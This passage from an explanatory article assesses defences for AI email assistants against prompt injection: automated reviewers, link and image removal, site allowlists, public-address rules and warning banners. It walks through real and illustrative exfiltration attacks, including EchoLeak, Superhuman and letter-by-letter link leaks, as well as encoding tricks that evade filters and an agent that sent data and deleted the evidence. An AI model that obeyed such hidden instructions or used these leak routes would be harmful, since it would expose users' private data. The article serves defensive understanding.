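Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sealed copy, so it wouldn't help with an email the assistant has already sent. It could work better for deletion. Before an assistant applied a clean-up rule to a mailbox, ordinary code could list the messages it would delete, and a reviewer or the user could judge that list instead of the rule.

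### Can one model guard another?

Wang and colleagues object to relying on a model to review actions, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the reviewer in the same way, and making both models more capable doesn't remove the problem. They also argue that the reviewer lacks information that only the user has. A request like "read the file and follow its instructions" seems to authorize whatever the file contains, and no model can infer a limit that the user never expressed.

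Xiang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, share the worry but think some security decisions depend too much on context for fixed rules. They propose using a model only under tight constraints. It should receive short, structured descriptions of the agent's proposed actions, never raw text from outside, and answer one narrow question. Ambiguous cases should go to a person. For example, if a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, only that user can say what counts as urgent.

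Auto mode follows part of this advice by removing tool results from the reviewer's input. Anthropic argues that an attacker has to get past the detector, take over Claude, and make Claude propose an action that looks safe to a reviewer that never received the attacker's text. That is much harder than fooling one model. But the reviewer still reads the tool calls, which a manipulated agent writes. An attacker can make the body of an outgoing email as long and persuasive as they like, so an email reviewer would need to treat the body with suspicion or receive only the recipient, the attachments and where the attachments came from.

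Removing the attacker's text doesn't help if the user repeats it. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much various defences leave open, gave Claude Code instructions to make particular calls. When an instruction was in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every call tested. That is reasonable when the user means it, but a user who pastes a stranger's instructions into the chat gives them her own authority.

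The objection about missing intent is harder to answer. Passing ambiguous actions to a person leaves the decision to someone who may not look closely. In Yan's simulated day, the automated reviewer passed every overreaching action to the participants, who approved almost half of them. But Wang and colleagues' comparison favors people too much. They treat the user as the only reliable authority on what she wants, which is true if she thinks about the request. Anthropic makes the more useful comparison. It describes auto mode as a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise skip approvals and arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

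### Auto mode reaches email

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It is now the starting mode in Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Claude had become able to send Gmail messages only two months earlier, according to Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026). By default, it then asked before sending each email. It also asked before sharing, moving or trashing files in Google Drive, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*. In a session that starts in auto mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action, so Claude may no longer ask before sending a message, even if the user never changed a setting.

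Anthropic says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but it has published results only for Claude Code. Nobody has published a miss rate for forwarded contracts or wrongly deleted mail. In its permissions guide for the Chrome version, Anthropic advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider switching back to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. For email, following that advice means watching Claude's outgoing messages or changing the new default.

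## Removing links and images that can carry data out

A confirmation step covers tool calls, and displaying an answer to the user isn't a tool call. An assistant that asks before every email and deletion can therefore still leak private data through a web address in a summary it displays. Developers remove links to prevent this.

### How an address carries data

A web address names a site, but it can also carry text to that site. When someone searches a shop's site for red shoes, the browser typically requests an address made up of the site's name, such as shop.example, a path, such as /search, and the text ?q=red+shoes. The site uses the last part to run the search, but that part can hold any other text. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so an attacker who owns a site can read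 the text in its logs.

Microsoft (2025) explains that images in an assistant's answer are more dangerous than links because the browser requests an image's address immediately to draw the picture. It requests a link's address only when someone clicks the link.

In the unread-mail example, suppose that the assistant can also search the user's documents, one of which has the title "Draft redundancy list". A leak would happen like this:

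1. Hidden text in the ninth email tells the assistant to end its summary with an image from the attacker's site, and to put the title of a recent document in the image's address.
2. The assistant writes the summary and adds the address.
3. The mail program displays the summary and requests the image.
4. The attacker's site logs the request, including the title.

The user has clicked nothing, and sees an ordinary summary with a small logo or a broken image below it.

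### EchoLeak

The best-known case of such a leak is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security found in January 2025. A single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, leak data from a company's internal files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports without repeating it. The victim didn't have to click anything, but had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve both the email and internal material.

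The attack got past three protections. A classifier missed the instructions because they were worded like an ordinary business request to the recipient. A filter that removed outside links did not catch a less common way of writing them. Microsoft had also set a *content security policy*, which restricted the browser to loading images from listed sites. But one listed address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from other sites, so the browser sent the request containing the data to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

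Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, so customers didn't have to install anything. It had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's recent changes to Copilot include removing links written in the overlooked style and embedded images from external content.

### Which addresses to allow

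Developers can block all outside images. They can also judge a web address by whether its site is known to be bad, whether its site is on a list of permitted sites, where the assistant got the address, or whether the address was already public. The comparison below applies each rule separately to four addresses that might come up in the unread-mail example.

| Address | No outside images | List of bad sites | List of permitted sites | Source of the address | Already public |
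|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image on the attacker's new site, with the document title in its address | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked or warning |
| The same address as a link to click | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked or warning |
| Image that sends the title through a permitted site | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked or warning |
| Personal parcel-tracking link in a real email | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked unless the carrier is listed | Blocked | Blocked or warning |

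#### Refusing outside images

Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, so Google says EchoLeak's image route doesn't apply to it. The rule covers every outside address, so an attacker can't get around it by crafting a clever one. Users lose some charts and product photos, which matters little in a mail summary but more in an assistant for shopping or research. Ordinary links remain and still leak data if the user clicks them.

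The software has to apply the rule before the browser displays the answer. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that started when the victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Copilot converted its answers to harmless text only after it finished writing them. The browser displayed each answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image before the conversion began. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too and says it has no evidence of malicious use.

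The rule also has to cover every place the assistant's output appears. Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent, could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval, and Willison reported in May 2026 that images in those emails could leak data when the user opened the emails. Messaging apps create a similar problem because they automatically request a linked page to show a preview, so a plain link leaks data as readily as an image does. The security company PromptArmor found that OpenClaw users who talk to their agent through Telegram are exposed by default.

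#### Checking for known bad sites

Google's filter replaces links it classifies as unsafe with "suspicious link removed". It protects users well against established phishing sites, and it causes little inconvenience because most legitimate links remain.

Checking links against a list of bad sites is a weaker defence against leaks, because the list contains only sites that somebody has already reported. An attacker can register a new site for the purpose, and the assistant composes the full address from the user's data moments before the request. Google describes its detection as "based on" Safe Browsing, so the filter may use other signals that catch some new addresses.

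A filter could instead search each address for private data, but an attacker can tell the assistant to disguise the data first. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, built a filter that undid several common encodings before looking for a secret. It failed every time against a simple letter-substitution cipher that it hadn't been built to undo. An attacker can also have the assistant send the data in pieces. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, split a secret key into four-character fragments that could each pass for routine technical data. Splitting the key made the attack less reliable because the model had to follow more complicated instructions.

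#### Allowing only listed sites

Software that uses a list of permitted sites blocks any site not on the list. Lan and colleagues tested such a list on an agent using qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. The agent read a web page containing instructions to send a secret key to an outside server. All 30 attacks succeeded without protection, and none succeeded with the list. With a strongly worded warning telling the model never to follow instructions from web content, two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded.

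Experiments by Rahman and Kim suggest why warnings are unreliable. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, never leaked a secret when a web page contained any of ten fairly obvious requests for it. When the page presented the secret as a routine part of a request, such as a checksum, the model leaked it in up to 100% of trials, depending on the wording. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three wordings of the checksum trick would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. A site list blocks all of these wordings because it checks only the destination, not the text. In both papers, however, the attacker's site was clearly not on the list, which is the easiest case.

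Redirects weaken lists of permitted sites. A page on one site can send the browser to another, as shortened links do. If the software checks only the first site, an attacker can use a link to a permitted site that redirects to their own. Checking every redirect solves this, but it doesn't help if the permitted site fetches the attacker's page itself, as Teams did in EchoLeak, because the browser never receives the second address. A permitted site can also store the data where the attacker can read it.

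The case most like the unread-mail example involved Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. Willison reported in January 2026 that a malicious email could take over the assistant when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. The assistant then sent the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial and medical ones, to the attacker through Google Forms. Superhuman had allowed images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms. Superhuman has since fixed the problem. The table includes this case and four other failures of site lists.

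| Product | Permitted site | How data could get out |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Microsoft Teams | The site fetched the attacker's address |
| Copilot enterprise search (SearchLeak) | Bing | The site fetched the attacker's address |
| Superhuman | Google Docs | A form stored the data for the attacker |
| Salesforce Agentforce | A domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered the domain and received the data |
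| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own service for developers | The site accepted files into the attacker's account |

Reddy and Gujral include strict lists of permitted sites among the measures that should have stopped EchoLeak. Their assessment is theoretical, and Microsoft already had a list. A list is strict enough only if nobody can use a permitted site to pass data to an outsider, and Microsoft and Anthropic failed to ensure this even for their own sites.

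Lists also suit some users much better than others. A short list works for a company whose assistant needs only three internal services, but not for a person whose mail contains links to hundreds of shops, schools and newspapers. OpenAI adds that an overly strict list causes frequent false alarms, which can teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

#### Tracking where an address came from

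According to Willison, Anthropic lets Claude's page-fetching tool open only exact addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned. Ordinary code therefore blocks any address that Claude has assembled from the user's data, even if the site is reputable.

The rule originally had a third permitted source, the links on pages Claude had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited this with a site whose pages led Claude through a series of links, one letter at a time. The links contained no private data when the site offered them, but the order in which Claude opened them revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and has stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

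The fix makes Claude less useful for research, which often involves following links from one page to the next. The same rule would be awkward in an email assistant, because a link in a message comes from neither the user nor a search. A user who wanted the assistant to check on a parcel would have to paste the tracking link into the chat.

#### OpenAI's public-address rule

OpenAI also checks exact addresses, but asks whether each one existed independently of the conversation. Its rule, which it published in January 2026, works in three steps:

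1. A crawler, a program that browses the public web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. Before an agent automatically opens a page or loads an image, the software looks for the exact address in this index.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it. If not, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user.

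The warning is titled "Check this link is safe". It shows the address and a notice that the link may share information from the conversation with another site. The user can then copy the link or open it.

If the assistant added "Draft redundancy list" to an address, the new address would almost certainly not be in the index, even if the site were well known. Redirects also matter less than they do for site lists, because an address recorded before the conversation contains none of the user's data to pass on. But OpenAI does not promise that an indexed page is honest or free of malicious instructions.

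The rule causes problems mainly for private and new addresses. Parcel-tracking links, invitations to shared documents and password resets are often unique to one person, so a public crawler shouldn't have them. An assistant that opened links in email under this rule would probably warn users about many legitimate ones. Addresses that users type into the chat themselves seem to be exempt, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Embrace The Red, the blog of the security researcher Rehberger, who reported the image leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in 2023.

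OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a malicious email from 2025 that mixed plausible office tasks with a request to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of the tests in which a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails, which gave OpenAI a practical reason to limit the damage from attacks instead of relying on ChatGPT to recognize them. OpenAI now uses a mechanism called Safe Url to detect when ChatGPT is about to send an outside party something it learned in a conversation. The software then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

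Safe Url covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and both searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's first version of the protection, from December 2023, was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. Embrace The Red also warns that developers of new features may not know the mechanism exists.

### How much a choice of address can reveal

Even if every permitted address is public, the agent's choice among them can depend on private data, and whoever runs the site can see that choice. If the rules permit N addresses on sites an attacker can watch, each request conveys at most log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 1,024 addresses, the limit is 10 bits per request. R requests convey at most R × log₂ N bits.

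The agent can also send a signal by opening none of the addresses, which adds one more possible message. This matters only when there are few addresses. With a single address, the attacker can still learn one bit from whether the agent opens it. Microsoft describes this kind of leak for tool calls in general.

A request that carries ten bits can reveal very little of a document but a large part of a short secret. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, which is just under 20 bits, so two requests could be enough to convey it. A 40-character document title, at 5 bits per character, would need 20 requests. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company is planning redundancies, needs only one bit.

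Shortening the list of addresses does little to reduce the leak, because halving the list removes only one bit from each request. Limiting the number of requests reduces it more. Embrace The Red suggests caching each page for a few minutes, so that a repeat request never reaches the site, or preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. If an attacker had only 36 addresses, a ban on repeats would limit the leak to about 140 bits per session, after which the agent would have no addresses left. But the ban would hardly hinder an attacker with 1,024 addresses, since 1,023 would remain after the first request.

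Lan and colleagues therefore propose limiting the rate of requests in each session and examining requests together instead of one by one. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a program that gives each destination a budget of bits, which refills at a set rate. When the budget runs out, the program delays or cancels further suspicious requests. If developers applied this to the agent's choice of addresses, a budget of 30 bits would allow three choices among 1,024 addresses, because each choice can carry 10 bits. The same budget would also interrupt an agent that had a good reason to read a dozen pages on one site.

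The formula gives an upper limit, and an agent may not choose reliably enough to reach it. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how close agents come. They offered an agent four references on different subjects, one of which matched its current task, so each choice could convey at most two bits. The agent sent a visible request in 98.7% of trials, and in 93.8% of those the researchers correctly identified which reference matched the task. In a larger test with four agents and three models, the researchers used an average of 6.5 such choices per question to reconstruct the concepts in users' questions, scoring 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that combines completeness and accuracy.

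These agents were opening the pages most relevant to the user's task, not obeying an order to reveal anything. That may explain why four existing defences for agents changed the score by less than 0.03. None of the four was a public-address rule, which would at least force an attacker to get every page into the index in advance instead of composing new options for each user.

Liang and colleagues propose that the agent load a fixed number of pages without regard to private information, then choose among the saved copies. If it always opens all four references, an observer can no longer tell from its requests which one it needed. This reduced the score from 0.89 to 0.39, but the agent has to fetch pages it doesn't use. The figure log₂ N covers only the choice of address. The timing of a request can also carry information, though less reliably. When Liang and colleagues used delays to signal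 one of four options, they identified the right one 58.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Leaks that bypass the displayed answer

Filtering an assistant's answer doesn't affect addresses the assistant opens with a tool. *Gemini Browsing Tool*, by the security company Tenable, describes a data leak through such an address, which Tenable reported to Google on 16 April 2025. Google had already restricted images and links in Gemini's answers, and Tenable observed that Gemini sent links through a Google address first. But injected instructions could make Gemini's browsing tool open an address containing the user's location and the personal details Gemini had saved, and Gemini didn't ask for confirmation.

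Google told Tenable on 18 June that it had fixed the problem, and Tenable confirmed this the next day. Five days before the fix, Google had published its list of five defences and said that EchoLeak's image route didn't apply to Gemini. That was true, but the same kind of data could still leave through the browsing tool.

Other products have had similar gaps. In September 2025 Willison described an attack on the agent in Notion, a program for notes and documents. A PDF contained hidden instructions to put client data into a web address and pass it to the agent's search tool, which accepted complete addresses as well as search terms. In the main experiment by Lan and colleagues, 423 of 480 attacks made the agent contact the attacker's server. The success rate is high partly because the researchers used a small model and placed the secret directly in the text it read. The agent's final answer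 looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so a filter that examined only final answers would have missed nearly all of these leaks. Developers therefore need to check addresses when requests leave the system, whether the requests come from an image, a browsing tool or a link preview.

In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI's head of security recommends it for people at elevated risk and acknowledges that it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison approves of the design because it relies on fixed rules instead of a model's judgement, but he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. ChatGPT can still read malicious instructions in Lockdown Mode, and these can make its answers wrong.

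## Warning banners and notices of blocked attacks

Unlike confirmation steps and link removal, a message to the user can't stop an attack by itself, so its value depends on what she can still do when it appears. If the product has blocked the attack, a notice only informs her afterwards. A warning before a choice, such as ChatGPT's question about an unfamiliar link, reaches her while she can still back out. A standing label marks a feature as risky whether or not anyone is attacking, and she usually sees it before turning the feature on.

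### Google's notices

Google gives administrators the wording of two notices that users may receive when Gemini flags something in their emails or files:

| What Gemini flagged | Notice |
|---|---|
| Some of the messages or documents | "Some content was excluded for security reasons" |
| All of the messages or documents, or an attempted injection in the conversation itself | "A security risk was identified and blocked" |

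If Gemini detected the hidden text in the ninth unread email, the user would get a summary of the other eight and the notice about excluded content. Neither wording of the notice names the email, so she might have to compare the summary with her inbox to find the missing one. This matters most when Gemini has mistakenly left out a real invoice. Google asks users to send feedback if they think Gemini made a mistake, but she can't judge that until she knows which email it excluded.

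A Google help page for Gemini in Gmail gives general advice, such as avoiding links from untrustworthy sources and being careful with files from unknown senders. Users can report an email as phishing, a file as abusive, or an answer as inaccurate or unsafe. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* gives nearly the same advice for the separate Gemini app.

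Neither help page explains when Gemini refuses to answer and when it only leaves out the malicious email. Refusing is safer, but an attacker could then block a user's whole summary with one obvious injection.

### What a notice can do after a block

Google says it shares details of blocked attacks so that users can "watch out for similar attacks in the future". Any protection from the notice therefore depends on what users do after reading it.

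Knowing which email contained an attack is most immediately useful for handling the email itself, which stays in the inbox when Gemini leaves it out of a summary. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) describes an email found by Barracuda that contained hidden instructions for the assistant and, for the human reader, a password-protected attachment with the password in the text. Blocking the instructions does nothing about the attachment. A user who learns that the email contained hidden text has good reason not to open the attachment, but a notice that some content was excluded doesn't give her that reason. In another of Barracuda's examples, the hidden text told the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a vendor's payment details. An employee who knew about that could warn whoever pays the invoices.

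Users can also report the attack, though it is unclear how much their reports improve the detector. Gavish lists four ways Google collects new attacks: human testers, automated testing, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public disclosures. The list doesn't include user reports, but Google may use them elsewhere, such as in Gmail's phishing filters.

Google emphasizes that these notices make users more cautious later, but the evidence for this is thin. In the study of manipulated agents by Li and colleagues, more than 90% of the people who noticed an attack after seeing one of the two more active warnings said they would be more careful in future, but they were only stating an intention, minutes after the event. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* lost most of their extra alertness after a single task that went well.

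### OpenAI's labels and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI relies more on warnings shown before anything has gone wrong. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an "Elevated Risk" label now used for a short list of features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex. When a developer gives Codex access to the internet, for example, the settings screen shows the label and explains what changes, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. On the same screen, the developer can reduce the risk by restricting Codex to listed sites. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once its security has improved enough for general use.

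A label like this can help someone decide whether to connect a mailbox, but it provides no new information when a malicious email arrives months later. OpenAI gives no figures on whether the labels change what people choose.

Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI announced on the same day, takes many of those decisions away from the user. It was available only to organizations before it was extended to personal accounts, and OpenAI said most users don't need it. The setting turns off agent mode and Deep Research and limits web browsing to saved copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. ChatGPT may also stop showing images in ordinary answers, although users can still upload their own, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

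Lockdown Mode suits email poorly because it also limits or turns off live connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. A personal user who wants a summary of her inbox might have to choose between the summary and the protection. Administrators of company accounts can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available, so they could presumably allow ChatGPT to read mail but not send it. If they allow sending, data could still leak through email. OpenAI acknowledges that "risk may remain through enabled Apps", in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

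### Three warnings in one experiment

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether warnings help people notice a manipulated assistant. They built a test platform called HAT-Lab, short for Human-Agent Trust Laboratory, with nine tasks such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip and answering email. The 303 participants each did three tasks and saw one of three warnings:

- a static notice, shown once at the start
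- a persistent reminder, consisting of a small icon and a warning beside every answer
- an interrupting alert, which stopped the work when the agent produced suspicious output and required the user to acknowledge it

The researchers asked afterwards whether people had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as sensing the attack. By this generous measure, 8.6% sensed an attack with the static notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Only 2.7% with the static notice and 17.2% with the alert could describe what had happened, so some of the people who sensed something may have been guessing or reacting to an unrelated oddity.

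The static notice was close to useless as a warning, since only 24% of the people who received it noticed it. Its exact effect is impossible to determine because everyone who did the tasks was given some kind of warning.

Inconsistent group sizes also weaken the comparison. Li and colleagues describe randomly assigning people to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. With either set of numbers, chance would not easily produce the gap between the static notice and the alert, but it could easily produce the gap between the reminder and the alert. If the second set is right, however, the groups were not balanced as the paper describes, and the people in them may have differed in other ways.

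#### Why the alert did little for email

The alert's effect depended heavily on the task. The table gives the share of people who sensed the attack in four of the nine.

| Task | What the manipulated agent did | Static notice | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | Stopped searching and made up its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letters | Spelled "University" as "Universität" | 6.3% | 40% |
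| Trip planning | Added $10 to one company's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Sent personal information to the attacker, then deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. A person who has just seen an alert can spot a strange spelling or look up a citation in seconds, while checking a fare or an email exchange takes more work. They conclude that a warning should interrupt people and make the risk easy to verify.

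This explanation is plausible, but the email task also left less evidence to find. The attacker's message told the agent to collect personal details from other emails, send them in a reply, and delete both the message and the reply. Someone who looked through the mailbox after the alert could easily have found nothing wrong. Ordinary code could have copied the outgoing reply from the tool call before the deletion. Quoting that reply in the alert would have given people something to check.

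The email figures are also very uncertain. If 60 people received the alert and each did three of the nine tasks, about 20 of them did the email task, so 15% is about three people. The study therefore can't establish that an interrupting alert helps with email.

#### Warnings that increase trust

Among people who missed the attacks, those who saw reminders or alerts often reported a larger increase in trust than those who saw only the static notice. Their comments show that they took the warnings as evidence that someone was looking after their safety, even though the agent they were using was following an attacker's instructions. One IT professional wrote that the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety", and another participant had more confidence in tools with alerts and visible monitoring.

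Li and colleagues also read the alert group's high pleasantness ratings too favorably, as a sign that people value the interruption. The high score, 4.59 out of 5, came from people in that group who hadn't noticed an attack, while those who had noticed one gave 3.96. People may like a product with alerts because the alerts reassure them, which is a poor reason to think the alerts work.

The same could happen with a mail summary. A user who reads that Gemini has excluded some content may reasonably conclude that it checked everything, and then believe the summary of the other eight emails. If one of those has a hidden instruction that the detector missed, the notice has made the false summary more convincing.

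### What browser makers learned

Web browsers have warned people about dangerous sites for much longer, and early laboratory studies of those warnings were discouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2006 study in which 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through a warning without reading it. In another study, researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people and found that interrupting them helped, as did the design of the interruption. The phishing succeeded with 90% of those who got Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who got its interrupting warning, and none of those who got Firefox's interrupting warning.

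Laboratory volunteers may click through warnings because they feel safe or want to finish the task, so Akhawe and Felt measured what people did in ordinary browsing. They counted more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite the warning.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
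| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, far more than the laboratory work had suggested. The warnings filled the page and blocked the way to a site. A yellow banner above a finished summary does not block anything, so the low percentages in the table do not show how many people would act on it.

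The warnings that people ignored most were also the least reliable. The list of malicious and phishing sites was almost always accurate, but browsers often can't verify a site's identity because its owner has set something up badly. People who keep running into harmless errors have little reason to stop for the next one. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of identity error more often and faster than the rarer types, as one would expect if they had become used to it. Psychologists call this *habituation*, and approval fatigue in AI assistants is much the same thing. Chrome also repeated its identity warning on every visit, whereas Firefox by default remembered sites the user had accepted. Akhawe and Felt suspect that this contributed to the large gap between the browsers, and recommend that designers limit the number of warnings people see.

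People's existing opinion of a site also seems to affect whether they heed a warning about it. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that browsing history affected whether Chrome users heeded a malware warning. Users may likewise ignore an email assistant's warning about a message from a supplier they have dealt with for years, even though an attacker may have taken over the supplier's account.

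Akhawe and Felt found that making people click more times to get past a browser warning didn't reliably deter them. In Firefox's three-click identity warning, 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. Hardly anyone opened the explanations. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of identity warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details". People's decisions varied with the type of error in Chrome, which put the specific error in the main text, but the type made little difference in Firefox, which showed the error only in a later dialog.

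Google's banner for Gemini has a "Learn more" link to general help. If people ignore it as often as they ignored the links in browser warnings, nearly all of them will decide what to do based only on the banner's one sentence.

### When most banners are false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and the detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless emails. These numbers are assumptions, since Arntz doesn't report how common such emails are and Google hasn't published error rates for its detector on ordinary mail.

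Out of a million emails, 100 contain an attack and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the 1,095 banners, 95 are real, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of emails with an attack, *d* the share of attacks detected and *f* the share of harmless emails flagged, then

share of banners that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

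| Assumption | Share of banners that are real |
|---|---|
| As above | 9% |
| The detector catches every attack | 9% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless emails instead of 0.1% | 49% |
| One email in 1,000 contains an attack | 49% |
| One email in 100,000 contains an attack | 1% |

Reducing false alarms improves the banner's reliability far more than catching more attacks does. For nine in ten banners to mark real attacks, the detector could flag only about one harmless email in 95,000. Google's other defences make this harder, because the more attacks they block, the fewer are left among the emails that Gemini checks. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware.

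Under the original assumptions, someone who receives 50 emails a day and has the assistant read all of them would see about 18 false banners a year and fewer than two real ones. Though infrequent, the false banners are enough to teach her that banners are usually wrong. Each one also means that the assistant left out a genuine email. If the product doesn't identify the emails it excludes, she will eventually miss something important.

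Users are right to relax a little when an email has no banner. With the same numbers, about one in 200,000 emails that pass the detector contains an attack, compared with one in 10,000 before the check. But the 95% detection rate is an average over all attacks. An attacker who can test messages on their own account can keep rewriting one until the detector lets it through, and the one-in-200,000 figure doesn't apply to that message.

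### What a banner should contain

If most banners may be false, the user needs to be able to check one quickly. For the ninth email, a useful notice might look like this:

> **This summary covers 8 of your 9 unread emails.**
> Left out: "October invoice", from accounts@supplier.example.
> It contains hidden text written for an AI assistant: "Forward the signed contract to…"
> The assistant has not sent, deleted or changed anything. The email is still in your inbox, so don't open its attachments or reply to it.
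>
> Show all hidden text | Report phishing | This is a mistake

From the name of the email she knows what is missing from the summary, and from the quotation she can judge the alarm in a few seconds. Hidden text about forwarding a contract is unlikely to have an innocent explanation. If the quotation were an invisible line added by a newsletter program, she could report the mistake and read the email herself. All of this belongs in the notice, not behind a link, because few people open links in warnings.

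Ordinary code should fill in the notice's details from the mailbox and the log of tool calls. The notice should say that nothing was sent or deleted only if the log confirms it. If the assistant acted before the detector flagged the email, the notice should list what it did. The product should display the notice outside the area where the model writes, so users can tell it from a fake alert like the one in the Gemini summary that Figueroa described.

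A button for including the blocked email in the summary anyway would be convenient when the alarm is false. But a user who has learned that banners are usually wrong might also click it during a real attack, which would give the hidden instructions another chance to work. Reading the email herself is less risky. The text can still deceive her, but the hidden instructions don't reach a model that can forward her contract.

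Li and colleagues favor interrupting the user, while the browser research supports showing few warnings. A product can accommodate both by showing an unobtrusive notice when the software has already contained the problem, and interrupting only when the user is about to do something the flagged email might have prompted. If she starts to reply to the supplier, opens the attachment or asks the assistant to pay the invoice, a warning that quotes the hidden text would appear while she can still change her mind.

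## What gets past all three measures, and what limits the damage then

Even if the user's email program has all three measures and each works as designed, the ninth email can still do harm if no detector recognizes the attack. An ordinary mistake by the assistant can also do harm.

### Harms that remain

#### A false summary

A prompt injection can make an assistant give the wrong invoice amount, which the user then pays. There is no tool call to approve and no link to remove. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) separates injections meant to change which tools an agent uses from those meant to change only the content of its calls and answers. A confirmation step can pause an unexpected call, but the software can't distinguish a summary with one wrong number from any other summary.

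*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) measured a similar attack on summaries of computer security logs. The attacker planted a fake end-of-log marker, followed by a verdict that everything was harmless. Against simple defences, 96% of the summaries left out the real attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Hardly any stated the planted verdict outright, so a filter searching for it would have missed nearly all of them. Limiting the model's free text reduced the attack's success rate to 38%.

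An email program could use ordinary code to copy the amount from the invoice's visible text and display it beside the summary. That would have exposed the hidden text in Gibney's test. It wouldn't help if the visible amount were false, but that kind of fraud is old and works without an assistant.

#### Harmful text in an email the user requested

The user asks the assistant to tell her accountant that the supplier's invoice is due. The hidden instructions make it add a link to a fake payment page. She asked for this email and the recipient is correct, so only the body is wrong. The accountant has good reason to trust the email because it comes from her.

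The confirmation step helps here only if she reads the whole message. If she has allowed the assistant to email her accountant without approval, nobody reads the message before it goes out. Link removal may not help, since a filter on the assistant's answers doesn't necessarily check outgoing mail.

#### Private data in an email the user requested

She then asks for a reply to the supplier about a delivery date, and the assistant adds the price from a competitor's offer. The assistant is allowed both to read the offer and to reply to the supplier. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) describes this type of leak, in which each action satisfies the rules but the combination is a breach. Like the invoice file in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the reply looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where its contents came from.

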